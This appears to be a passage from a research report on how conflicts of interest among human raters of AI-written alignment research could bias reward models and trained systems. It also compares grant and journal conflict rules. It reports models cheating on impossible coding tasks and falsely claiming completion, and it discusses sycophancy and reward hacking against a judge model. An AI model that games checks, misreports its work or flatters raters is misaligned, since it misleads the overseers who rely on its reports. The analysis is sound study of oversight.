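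Raters from other fields would help with both problems, at least for part of the work. A statistician with no connection to AI safety can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and a security auditor can judge whether a monitoring system is easy to evade. But neither is well placed to judge whether a research direction matters. That judgement involves the most discretion, and it would still fall to the people most likely to have ties.

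## How a bias in ratings becomes a bias in the trained system

If a developer trains a research-writing system on biased ratings, the bias can affect everything the system writes afterwards, including papers that no conflicted rater sees. A biased journal reviewer, by contrast, affects only the papers they review. The size of the effect in a trained system depends mainly on how many raters share the bias and how strongly the developer optimizes the system for their ratings.

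### Averaging removes the noise and keeps the shift

A tie to a developer matters only when a paper bears on the developer's interests. Hanna has a reason to be generous to a paper that supports her employer's monitoring method, but not to one that criticises it. So the rating equation needs a shift that depends on both the rater and the conclusion:

*s* = *q* + *d* × *c* × *f* + *e*

As before, *q* is the paper's true quality and *e* is noise. The variable *c* is 1 if the rater has a conflict of interest and 0 otherwise, *f* is 1 if the conclusion favours the developer and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the number of points a conflicted rater adds to a paper's rating when the conclusion is favourable.

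Suppose 60% of raters are conflicted and each adds half a point to favourable papers. Those papers then score 0.3 points too high on average, while unfavourable papers get the scores they deserve. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but not this bias. If each rater's noise has a standard deviation of one point, the average of four ratings has a standard error of 0.5, which is large enough to hide the bias. The average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.1, so it looks precise, but for a favourable paper it is about three standard errors too high.

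Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, reach the same result for raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. They add that raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same random mistakes. If the noise of any two raters has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* raters are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine, and the standard error of their average is 0.33 of one rater's standard deviation instead of 0.1. The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, because nobody has directly measured it among the people whose ratings train language models.

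A reward model learns from many papers at once, so it can pick up a shift too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 ratings of different papers, half of them with favourable conclusions, and true quality also varies with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between the two groups' average scores then has a standard error of about 0.09, so a shift of 0.3 is easy to detect. Quality may be harder to learn, because the TASTE raters barely agreed about it when working alone, whereas a paper's abstract usually shows which side its conclusion favours. A reward model could therefore predict the raters' bias more reliably than it predicts the quality of the work.

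### How training multiplies the shift

Developers often limit how far training can move a system from its starting point. Let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability that the original system writes paper *y*, *π*(*y*) the probability that the trained system does, and *r*(*y*) the predicted score, or reward. Training then looks for the *π* that maximises

average reward − *t* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the trained system's papers. It is zero when the two systems are identical and positive otherwise. The number *t* sets the strength of the penalty, so a small *t* means hard training. The best possible system is

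*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*t*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, rewrite the quantity to be maximised as *t* log *Z* − *t* × KL(*π*, *π*\*). The first term is fixed, and the second is largest, at zero, when *π* equals *π*\*.

Now let the reward be *q* + 0.3*f*, which is what a perfect reward model would learn from the raters above. Every favourable paper gets an extra factor of exp(0.3/*t*). If favourable and unfavourable papers are equally good, the factors that come from quality are the same on average for both groups and cancel. What remains is

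new odds of a favourable conclusion = old odds × exp(0.3/*t*)

The table applies this to an invented system that favours the developer in half of its papers before training. The second column assumes the quality of its papers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so training raises average quality by 0.09/*t*.

| *t* | Gain in average quality | Favourable share if 60% of raters are conflicted | Favourable share if 10% are |
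|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 points | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 points | 65% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 points | 82% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 points | 95% | 62% |

A developer that wants better research has good reason to train hard, since the training in the top row hardly improves quality. But hard training also turns a modest bias into a nearly uniform verdict. The system in the bottom row writes better papers than before, so checking their quality would not reveal the problem. Replacing most of the conflicted raters helps a great deal but does not eliminate the bias. At *t* = 0.1, keeping the favourable share down to 52% would require fewer than 2% of raters to be conflicted.

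Half a point may be too large a shift. In the earlier experiments, auditors and forensic experts assigned to opposite sides differed by roughly 0.4 to 0.85 standard deviations, or about 0.2 to 0.4 per person if both sides leaned equally. With a shift of 0.2 points and 60% of raters conflicted, the favourable share at *t* = 0.1 would still be 77%. The value of *t* is more uncertain, because it depends on how the developer scales its rewards and how long it trains.

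In this model, a bias does harm only if it differs between favourable and unfavourable papers. If a lenient rater adds half a point to every paper, the extra factor is the same for all of them and is absorbed into *Z*. A rater who takes half a point off unfavourable papers does as much damage as one who adds half a point to favourable ones, because both create the same difference between the two groups.

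The effect can also occur without further training of the research-writing system, if a developer has the system write several drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Under the same assumptions, the kept draft would favour the developer 63% of the time with two drafts and 86% of the time with 16.

A bias can carry over to the trained system even when raters give no numerical scores. Many developers ask raters which of two outputs they prefer and fit a reward model to the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out a case in which bias raises the chance that raters prefer one output from 50% to 53%. The fitted reward for that output rises by 0.12 in log-odds. With a penalty strength of 0.1 on that scale, the trained system's odds of producing that output rather than the other more than triple.

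### If quality and conclusion are related

Favourable papers may be better or worse than unfavourable ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a rule that covers this case. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.) Training makes one kind of output more common exactly when the original system's average value of exp(*r*/*t*) is higher for that kind than for the rest.

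If quality in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, and favourable papers are better by *g* points on average, training on ratings with the 0.3-point bias multiplies the odds of a favourable paper by exp((0.3 + *g*)/*t*). Suppose the developer's method works, and papers that reach this conclusion are 0.2 points better because the evidence supports them. At *t* = 0.1, unbiased ratings would raise the favourable share from 50% to 88%, and the biased ratings would raise it to 99%. If favourable papers were instead 0.3 points worse, unbiased ratings would cut their share to 5%, while the biased ratings would leave it at 50%.

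An auditor can't diagnose a conflict of interest from the trained system's conclusions alone, because good evidence could properly lead to a large rise in favourable papers, and there could be a substantial bias even if the share of favourable papers stays the same.

The spread of quality within each group also matters, because hard training concentrates on the highest-scoring papers. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points among favourable papers and 0.3 among unfavourable ones, this difference multiplies the odds at *t* = 0.1 by 33, more than the factor of 20 from the raters' bias. At *t* = 1 the same difference hardly matters. Shapira and colleagues warn that the direction of the drift can therefore reverse as training gets harder.

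They make a similar point about comparisons. The direction of the bias in the fitted reward depends on the average strength of raters' preferences in log-odds, so counting how often raters prefer the favourable paper can give the wrong answer. Raters might prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the unfavourable paper is excellent. The favourable paper then wins most pairings, but the fitted reward is higher on average for unfavourable papers.

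### If raters lean in opposite directions

Employees of one developer are probably biased in the same direction, but researchers with different agendas may not be. If 30% of raters add half a point to papers that support Piotr's approach to detecting deception and another 30% subtract half a point, the average shift is zero. Their disagreement adds noise, which more ratings will reduce. If 40% add half a point and 20% subtract it, the average shift is 0.1 points, which at *t* = 0.1 raises the share of papers supporting Piotr's approach from 50% to 73%.

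Balance across the whole pool also isn't enough, because raters often score the topics they know. Piotr's allies may rate most papers on detection while their critics rate most papers on other subjects. The reward model could then learn a different bias for each topic, even though the two average out overall. It might also learn from clues about who is rating. Baig and colleagues reported that, in TASTE, models that saw example ratings often looked for the techniques that particular researchers preferred. A system trained to raise its scores could use the same clues to write for particular raters.

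Two opposed camps can share a bias against a third kind of paper, and balancing the panel between them would not prevent its effect. Suppose 10% of the untrained system's papers conclude that neither camp's method works, and both camps mark these down by half a point. The average penalty across the panel is 0.3, and at *t* = 0.1 such papers fall to about 0.5% of the total.

### Systems that learn to please

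Researchers first studied this mechanism in chatbots that agree too readily with their users, which is called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues write that a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on human feedback can also teach language models to mislead people.

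Shapira and colleagues tested whether a biased reward produces a biased system. They took factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When they had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of responses led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

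This supports the central step of the model, but only for agreement with users. They also didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to individual raters.

One of their untested conjectures bears on conflicts of interest. They expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, because such raters may reward answers that match their own beliefs. Kirgis and his colleagues used roughly this kind of rater when they asked authors to grade an AI agent's attempt at the authors' own research question, but they used the grades only for evaluation. If the conjecture is right, a developer that trained a system on such grades might teach it to reproduce the authors' approach.

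### Training a system to plan alignment experiments

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, come closest to training a system on expert ratings of alignment research. Ye did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Benton also co-authored TASTE. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to read a research proposal and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing.

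A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, replaced the human expert. It wrote a report on each plan and scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 represented the work of a median alignment researcher. Training Haiku directly on these scores raised them by 18 points but required roughly 100,000 gradings, far more than human experts could supply. Ye and Benton therefore looked for ways to get the same improvement with fewer gradings.

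The cheapest option was to let Haiku grade its own plans. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while Haiku's own grades kept rising. This is over-optimisation: past a certain point, a system raises its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes rather than doing better work. At its best, this approach achieved 39% of the 18-point gain, or about seven points. Ye and Benton could find that peak only by checking with the expert every 50 to 100 steps, and they report that over-optimisation is hard to reverse.

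Retraining the grader regularly on fresh expert reports was a better option, achieving the full gain with about a tenth as many expert gradings. Even this lighter version used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more at each update, while the whole first LMCA release had 1,458 ratings. A developer using human experts would need a great many hours of their time, and might find it hard to turn away raters with conflicts of interest.

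Fresh ratings correct over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores diverge from the raters' own, but not the errors that a conflict of interest can introduce into the ratings themselves. Ye and Benton measure success by the expert's own scores, so if the expert were biased, a method that recovered 100% of the gain would probably reproduce the bias. They gave their stand-in expert no conflict of interest and describe it as a simplification of real experts' preferences.

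In a second experiment, on short stories, Ye and Benton found that a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on full written assessments was much more resistant to it. This gives developers a reason to collect comments as well as scores. But comments from raters with conflicts of interest could pass on a bias that hardly appears in their scores, as the German court experiment suggests.

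The story-writing experiment also used no penalty for departing from the original model, so it had no *t*. In the simplest mathematical models of training without this penalty, each step multiplies the odds of a favoured output again, and stopping early has the same effect as a large *t*. Real training is more complicated, so the formula is better for working out the direction of a bias and what makes it worse than for predicting exact percentages.

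### A judge trained on LMCA ratings

The LMCA team has already used LMCA's ratings to train a judge, a model that scores other models' arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes how the team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, to give each critique a single digit from 0 to 9. The team tested the judge on critiques held back from training, using an error measure that Cooper and colleagues had defined for the dataset. This measure counts how often a model puts two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, and gives more weight to a mistake when the human ratings are further apart.

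| Judge, on one of five divisions of the data | Error on the original critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After 3 passes through the training data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer training run cut the error roughly in half with only 262 rated critiques. Most of the improvement in the main, three-pass runs came from spotting bad arguments. In one test, the human expert rated some AI-written critiques 0.1 or lower out of 1. The untrained model gave 29% of these critiques 0.9 or higher, and the trained model gave none of them such a high score.

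To check whether the judge had merely learned to recognise a style of writing, the team reworded the critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But this test can't show whether the judge also learned a rater's personal leanings, because a preference for a certain kind of argument would survive rewording and translation. The held-out critiques can't show this either, since one person rated nearly all of LMCA, and a judge that copied that rater's mistakes would score better on them than one that avoided those mistakes. There is no evidence that the rater leans in any particular direction. The team could check for copying by comparing the judge with the other raters on the critiques that more than one person scored.

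The team has not yet trained a system to write arguments that this judge will score highly, but calls doing so a natural next step. The team expects a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which a system exploits weaknesses in the judge instead of reasoning better. Ye and Benton's results suggest that this concern is justified, since their small grader also started out in rough agreement with the expert.

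### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. When raters notice a mistake, they give the paper a low score, and training makes that kind of mistake rarer. Training doesn't discourage the mistakes they miss, and those that make a paper more impressive may become more common. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI-written research is more heavily optimised for it.

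A conflict of interest would affect which mistakes reviewers catch. Mahoney's small groups of referees, for example, caught a mistake 25% of the time when the result suited them and 71% when it didn't. At those rates, if 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable papers each contained such a mistake, 75 of the favourable ones and 29 of the unfavourable ones would pass review. Of the flawed papers that passed, 72% would be favourable, and training on the resulting scores would push that share higher.

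The argument is plausible, but the evidence so far is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models make misleading claims, and do so more on harder tasks, but not that training on ratings has moved errors to places reviewers don't check. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch.

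The bias is an equal concern when someone combines many papers into one safety assessment. Systems trained on the same reward model share its biases, so ten papers that agree may be much weaker evidence than they seem. In the worked example, the untrained system gives a favourable report half the time when the developer's monitoring method does not work. If it always gives a favourable report on a method that works, each favourable paper doubles the odds that the method works, and ten independent papers multiply the odds by about 1,000. After training at *t* = 0.1 with 60% of raters conflicted, the system gives a favourable report on the faulty method 95% of the time. Ten favourable papers then multiply the odds by only about 1.6. A reader who didn't know about the biased ratings would have no reason to treat the second set of papers differently from the first.

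### The experiment still to be done

None of these studies trained a system on ratings from people with known conflicts of interest and measured the result. Shapira and colleagues tested how a biased reward affects a system's answers, and Ye and Benton tested how well a reward model passes an expert's judgements on to a system. Other experiments have shown that a conflict of interest can shift a professional's judgement. Together, these findings make it likely that conflicts of interest among raters would affect a system trained on their ratings, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

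A researcher could test this fairly cheaply with Ye and Benton's set-up. The researcher could add five points to the stand-in expert's score whenever a plan relies on one chosen technique, train one system on the altered scores and another on the originals, and count how often each proposes the technique. Altering only some of the scores would imitate a pool in which only some raters have a conflict of interest. An experiment with human raters would be slower and more expensive, and the researcher would first need a record of each rater's ties.

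## Conflict rules in grant and journal review, and how far they carry over

Research funders, journals and conferences already keep records of their reviewers' ties and use them to decide who may judge what. They wrote their rules for people judging other people's grant applications and papers. Much of this would also work for raters of AI-written alignment research, but the rules would not cover some of the ties that matter most there.

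### What each system counts as a conflict

NIH's rules rest on 42 CFR Part 52h, a regulation from its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), that distinguishes real conflicts from apparent ones. A reviewer has a real conflict if she, a close relative or a professional associate has an interest in an application that is likely to bias her evaluation. She has an apparent conflict if the interest would make a reasonable person question her impartiality. In either case, she normally takes no part in judging that application.

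NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) treats any payment the reviewer would receive from the grant itself as a conflict, even one dollar. Other financial benefits from the applicant's institution or lead researcher, including the value of shares the reviewer already owns, count once they exceed $10,000 a year. The policy also covers any other interest likely to bias the evaluation.

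The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, treats its panellists as special government employees, so federal criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to them. The form that panellists sign covers shareholdings of any size, and NSF treats an employer's financial interests as the panellist's own.

NeurIPS (2026) relies mostly on software to enforce its conflict rules. Authors and reviewers list their employers, advisers and other close ties on a profile, and the software hides each submission from reviewers who share an institution with its authors. The table compares the main rules.

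| | NIH grant panels | NSF panels | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employer | Conflict, though separate parts of a large institution can count as separate employers | Conflict, including consulting work | Conflict, including part-time consulting |
| Past employer | No fixed period, but benefits received in the past 12 months count towards the $10,000 | 12 months | 3 years |
| Prospective employer | Conflict if the reviewer is interviewing, has recently interviewed or is negotiating | Conflict if the institution is considering the reviewer | Not listed |
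| Shares | Conflict if all benefits together exceed $10,000 | Any amount | Not listed for reviewers |
| Fees and honoraria | Counted towards the same $10,000 | Any honorarium or award in the past 12 months | Not listed for reviewers |
| Co-authors | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years, original research only |
| Adviser or student | 10 years | No time limit for doctoral ties | No time limit for doctoral ties |
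| Who decides | The NIH official running the panel | The NSF programme officer, with ethics staff for waivers | Software, with the programme chairs handling doubtful cases |

The look-back periods seem to be conventions, since none of these documents gives evidence that a tie stops mattering after a particular time. NIH used a three-year period for mentors in 2012 and now uses ten years, in guidance it last updated in November 2026.

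Medical journals depend more on disclosure. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has a disclosure form for authors. On it, authors list all support for the work, however old, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months, with no minimum amount. Reviewers must tell the editor about anything that could bias them and step aside if the potential for bias exists, and editors must do the same for their own decisions.

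Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, instead limits the make-up of the whole author team. Its 2020 policy requires at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last, to have no relevant financial conflict. Unlike the American agencies, the European Research Council, an EU funder, lists scientific rivalry with the applicant as a conflict in its rules under the Horizon Europe programme.

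### One NIH panel meeting

Suppose Ruth, a biologist, agrees to join an NIH panel. The scientific review officer, who is in charge, first checks whether she can serve at all. She could not if she had a major role in one of the applications or would be paid from the grant. But she has two milder conflicts, because she wrote a paper with one applicant two years ago and has just interviewed for a job at another applicant's university. NIH calls these "out of the room" conflicts, which means she can join the panel but must stay away from those two applications.

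Before the meeting, Ruth signs an online certificate that either declares she has no conflicts or lists the applications from which she recuses herself. Until she signs, she can't submit scores or read other reviewers' critiques, as NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification* explains. If NIH already has a conflict on record for her and she ticks the box for no conflicts, she sees a warning but can still confirm her answer. If she discovers another conflict before the meeting, she has to certify again.

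Ruth never gets access to the two applications. When the panel reaches them, she leaves, and she gives them no score. At the end she signs a second certificate, described in NIH's *Post Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification*, to confirm that she was absent from those discussions. NIH does not tell applicants whether a particular reviewer had a conflict.

Suppose Ruth is one of very few people who understand the technique in her co-author's application. The review officer can ask for a waiver. HHS allows one only if there is no other practical way to get the expert advice and the conflict is not serious enough to be likely to affect the integrity of that advice. For an apparent conflict, HHS requires only that the review would otherwise be difficult or impractical and that its integrity would not suffer.

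The officer has to justify the waiver request in writing, and NIH's Deputy Director for Extramural Research has to approve it personally before the meeting. NIH considers each waiver for a particular reviewer and application, so nobody gets a general exemption for being an expert.

Alignment research could use a waiver rule like NIH's, because few people can judge some of the work. A developer that wanted Hanna to rate a paper about the developer's own monitoring method could easily write down its reasons and limit the exception to that paper. But it would also need approval from someone with no stake in the rating, which rules out its own managers, however senior. NIH similarly doesn't let the official who needs the expert grant the waiver. The developer should also have to show that it tried to find an outside rater and offered the access that rater would need.

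### Stepping aside from one item or from all of them

Ruth can still score every other application at the meeting, including those competing with her co-author's for the same money. Stepping aside therefore doesn't prevent a rater from helping a friend by marking down competitors. Suppose a rater steps aside from a friend's proposal, and the other raters give it an average of 3.5 out of 5. He is still one of four raters on a competing proposal that would average 3.6. If he lowers his score for it by one point, its average falls to 3.35 and his friend's proposal wins.

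NIH has stricter conflict rules where the competition is most direct. Researchers who apply to a targeted call with its own budget can't review any other application to that call. In reviews of contract bids, NIH excludes a reviewer with a conflict of interest from the whole meeting, and HHS allows an exception only if nobody else has the essential expertise.

NSF also appears to have tightened its conflict rules. Blackwell reports on the website Academic Jobs that since 3 August 2026, NSF staff and reviewers may not serve on a panel if they have an institutional conflict with any proposal before it. Garisto, in *NSF tightens conflict-of-interest rules for grant reviewers amid workforce shortages*, reports that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce in 18 months, and that researchers worried the change would add to the strain.

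Rating AI-written research is often like judging a contract competition. In TASTE, for example, raters scored three proposals that answered the same question. A rater with a stake in one proposal could affect its rank through the scores he gave the other two, so he should not rate any of the three.

A conflict of interest affects more papers when the ratings train a reward model, because marking down unfavourable papers biases the model as much as marking up favourable ones. Hanna would therefore have to withdraw from papers that criticise her employer's monitoring method as well as those that support it, and probably from papers about competing methods.

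### When the author is a model

Most conflict rules start from the names and institutions on an application. AI-written research may list neither, or may list ones that don't reveal the relevant conflict. NeurIPS states that "agents and LLMs [large language models] cannot be authors", because authors have to take responsibility for the content. The people who ran the system are therefore the authors. If a university group has a developer's model write a paper on monitoring, conflict-checking software flags reviewers with ties to the university or the group but not the developer's employees, even if the paper concludes that the developer's product is safe.

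Listing the model as an author would not solve this unless the software also connected it to the company. Even then, the software would miss developers that had no part in writing the paper but have a stake in its conclusion. A competitor's employee may be just as biased as Hanna, in the opposite direction.

Grant rules have a similar gap. Suppose a university applies to NIH to test a drug, and a reviewer owns $500,000 of shares in the drug's manufacturer. The $10,000 rule covers benefits from the applicant's institution or lead researcher, and the manufacturer is neither. The catch-all clause would probably bar the reviewer, but only if she or the review officer noticed the conflict. NSF's wording is broader, since panellists must stop work if a listed company is "involved in any way" in a proposal. That would arguably include the developer of a model that wrote the proposal.

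An organiser could fix much of this by recording the interested parties for each item as well as its authors. These would include the developer that built the system, any company whose product or safety claim the conclusion affects, and the people whose ideas the model used. The last group matters in cases like TASTE, where the AI-written proposals were developed from human ones. If the researchers who pitched the human proposals counted as authors, any rater they had mentored would have a conflict under NIH's ten-year rule.

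Counting past mentors as conflicts would also leave fewer eligible raters. The TASTE raters had at most four years of experience in the field, so a ten-year period would cover every mentor they had had in it, and a three-year period would cover some raters' whole careers. NIH can use long periods because medical research has many more reviewers, and their careers are longer.

Another NIH exception would be easy for a company to misuse. NIH lets an employee of one part of a large institution review an application from another part if the two are independent enough and she has no responsibilities that significantly affect the other part. The exception covers Harvard's separate affiliates, but not the biology and chemistry departments of a single school. A developer might argue that its safety researchers are similarly separate from its product teams, but the two groups often hold shares in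 the same company, while a chemist at a university gains little when its medical school wins a grant.

The biggest difference is that a developer commissioning ratings of its own system's research both runs the process and has a stake in the result. It recruits the raters, holds their conflict-of-interest declarations and would decide on exceptions. NIH does not usually compete with its applicants, so its rules can concentrate on the reviewers. NIH and NSF also keep much of the process confidential, which helps reviewers speak frankly. If a developer did the same, outsiders would have to trust its claim that the raters were free of conflicts.

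The regulation does limit the organiser in one way, by capping federal employees at a quarter of any HHS panel unless another law provides otherwise. Whatever the original reason for this cap, a similar limit on a developer's employees would be easy to state and check. Cochrane's two-thirds rule works in much the same way, since it allows some members to have conflicts but limits how many.

However, limits that seem strict for a committee may be too loose for training. In the earlier worked example of hard training (*t* = 0.1), the favourable share would still rise from 50% to 84% if a third of raters were conflicted, and to 78% if a quarter were. A reward model is trained only on the average, so doubtful scores don't get the discussion a committee can give them before it decides.

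### Scientific disagreement

NIH has precise rules for money and joint papers but says little about scientific opinions. Its guidance lists "Working in the same scientific area" among the situations that are generally not conflicts. That is sensible, because otherwise experts could not review work in their own field. But it also means that Piotr's ten years of work on one method of detecting deception would not, by itself, keep him from judging a proposal to test whether the method fails.

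NIH also generally doesn't count reviews and commentaries as shared publications when checking for conflicts, and the NeurIPS rules say "Perspective pieces do not count." This exemption makes sense if the concern is personal loyalty, since running an experiment together usually creates a closer tie than signing a commentary. But it may be backwards if the concern is a shared research agenda. People who sign a position paper on how to make AI safe have publicly committed themselves to the same view, whereas collaborators on an experiment may disagree about what it means.

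An archived NIH page, *COI Information*, warned of a possible conflict where a reviewer had "longstanding scientific or personal differences with an applicant". NIH's current guidance does not list such differences among the common conflicts. The older wording, like the European Research Council's rule on rivalry, concerns a dispute with a person. A rater cannot have a longstanding dispute with a newly trained model, but may have spent years arguing against the conclusion it reached.

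ICMJE's definitions are better here because they include academic competition and intellectual beliefs as possible sources of conflict. But ICMJE leaves the reviewer and the editor to decide when either is serious enough to matter.

The remaining safeguards are the catch-all clauses and a reviewer's own conscience. HHS requires reviewers who feel unable to be objective to recuse themselves, and relies on their "professionalism" to report conflicts. But it is much harder for reviewers to judge their own objectivity than to say whether they worked for a company last year. The forensic experts and the agents in the valuation experiments were poor judges of how far their roles had influenced them. Mahoney's referees could have sincerely signed a statement that they were objective.

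Banning reviewers with strong opinions would exclude expertise and let authors get rid of their critics. NeurIPS already faces the second problem, because it lets people declare a personal conflict outside its standard categories that only the programme chairs can see. If the chairs doubt the claim, they can ask a committee to investigate in confidence. A false declaration meant to influence who reviews a paper can lead to rejection.

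An organiser could ask raters whether the paper extends, competes with or contradicts a method they have published on in the past five years, and whether they are applying for money to continue that work. Raters can answer both questions without judging their own fairness, and an auditor can check the first answer against their publications.

Cochrane lets people who ran a trial help write a review of the evidence, but others must decide whether to include that trial and assess its quality. Piotr could likewise explain how his method works and correct factual errors in the AI-written paper, while another rater scores the paper.

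### Four raters under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer's AI system writes a paper concluding that the developer's monitoring method works and that Piotr's method of detecting deception does not. We can apply existing rules by treating the developer as the applicant's institution at NIH and NSF, and as the authors' employer at NeurIPS. Four people are asked to rate the paper.

Hanna works for the developer and holds $500,000 of its shares. Tomás left the developer 14 months ago, sold his shares and has not worked with anyone there since. Piotr has no tie to the company. Amina works for a non-profit evaluator that receives $200,000 of free computing a year from the developer, but she gets only her normal salary.

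| | NIH grant rules | NSF rules | NeurIPS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Tomás | Allowed, unless a recent colleague has a major role in the paper | Allowed, unless a recent collaborator is involved | Barred for another 22 months |
| Piotr | Allowed, unless he or the review officer thinks he would be biased | Allowed | Allowed |
| Amina | Unclear, so the review officer decides | Probably barred if the verdict could affect the free computing | Allowed |

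Hanna's case is easy because her job alone bars her under every set of rules. At NIH, she could still sit on the panel and score other applications, but at NSF she could not sit on the panel at all if the new rule works as Blackwell describes.

The rules differ most on Tomás, and none is consistently the strictest. The next table assumes that he last worked with his former colleagues on the day he left.

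| Time since Tomás left | NIH | NSF | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Barred, because his recent salary exceeds $10,000 | Barred | Barred |
| 14 months | Barred only if a former colleague has a major role | Barred only if a former collaborator is involved | Barred |
| 40 months | Allowed | Barred only if a former collaborator is involved | Allowed |

If Tomás had kept $8,000 of shares, NSF would bar him for as long as he held them, but NIH would not unless other benefits took his total over $10,000. The rules on colleagues may also not help when the author is a model. His closest friends may have trained the system, but a reviewer database can't match their names if they aren't listed on the paper.

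Conflict rules can also depend on the kind of job. ICML, another large machine learning conference, uses a three-year period for institutional ties but advises people to record recent internships as ties to individuals. A former intern at the developer could therefore review papers by staff she had never worked with. Many alignment researchers enter the field through short fellowships, so how an organiser classifies these would affect a large share of its raters.

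Piotr has the most direct stake in the paper's second conclusion, yet none of the three sets of rules clearly bars him from reviewing it. He may even be more likely than others to get the paper, because NeurIPS assigns papers partly by asking reviewers to bid for the ones they want, and a paper about his method is an obvious choice for him. An ICMJE journal would expect him to tell the editor about his interest, but the editor might still want him as a reviewer for his knowledge.

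Amina's case depends on whether a benefit to her employer counts as a benefit to her. NIH's $10,000 rule covers the reviewer, her close relatives and her professional associates, but not organisations. The official could still find a real or apparent conflict under the broader clauses. NSF's rules are clearer in principle, because they treat her employer's financial interests as her own, but somebody would still have to decide whether one rating could affect the supply of computing.

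A researcher whose paper is accepted at NeurIPS must disclose any hardware or cloud computing donated in the past 36 months, whatever its value. If the same researcher reviews a paper, their profile lists employers and personal relationships but has no field for such gifts. Alignment organisations that copy the conference's reviewer form would therefore miss one of the most common benefits that developers give to outside researchers.

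All of this assumes that the developer's name is on the paper. If a university group used the developer's model and submitted the paper as its own, NeurIPS would not automatically bar any of the four, including Hanna. At NIH, the rules on employment and money would no longer apply to her directly, leaving only the broader clauses. NSF might still bar her if it considered the developer involved.

### Conflict checks in studies of AI-written research

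Researchers who study AI-written papers don't yet have a standard way to report their reviewers' conflicts of interest. In *AISSISTANT*, Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues (2025) built a system that helps people write review and perspective papers in data science, then had independent reviewers score 48 of its papers. The researchers did no reviewing themselves and chose the reviewers partly on the basis of "conflict-of-interest checks", which they describe only briefly.

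Gaddipati and colleagues don't explain what their conflict-of-interest checks covered. A check for ties to their own institutes in Hannover would be useful, since the reviewers were judging the institutes' system. Ties to OpenAI could also matter, because its models wrote much of the text. So could ties to the published papers whose titles the system started from, since those papers' authors might have views on a new version of their work.

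The study also used GPT-5, another OpenAI model, to score the papers. GPT-5 gave lower scores than the human reviewers did. Its highest average for any group of perspective papers was 2.11, and for any group of review papers 1.96, while the highest human averages were 2.79 and 2.82. This is some evidence against general leniency, but the scores can't show whether GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models over others, because none of the papers came from another developer's models.

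Practice varied among the three studies described earlier. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed their reviewers' ties to the work, but Baig and colleagues did not report individual raters' ties. Three studies are too few to show what is typical.

A study could usefully report its raters' conflicts of interest without identifying anyone. It could state that it asked raters about employment, shares, funding, donated computing and published work on the method in question, and what period the questions covered. It could also report how many raters declared each kind of tie and which scores it removed because of them. If it published the results with and without those scores, readers could see whether the exclusions made a difference.

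## What disclosure, recusal, blinding and statistical checks achieve

An organiser who knows the raters' ties can publish them, stop conflicted raters from scoring some papers, hide where a paper came from, or check the scores statistically for bias. Researchers have tested most of these remedies in other fields, often with disappointing results, but nobody has tested them on ratings of AI-written alignment research.

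### Disclosure

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies partly on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure takes little effort and lets people with conflicts keep working. But it protects readers only if they can estimate how much a conflict has shifted a judgement and correct for it, and only if disclosing the conflict doesn't make the judgement worse.

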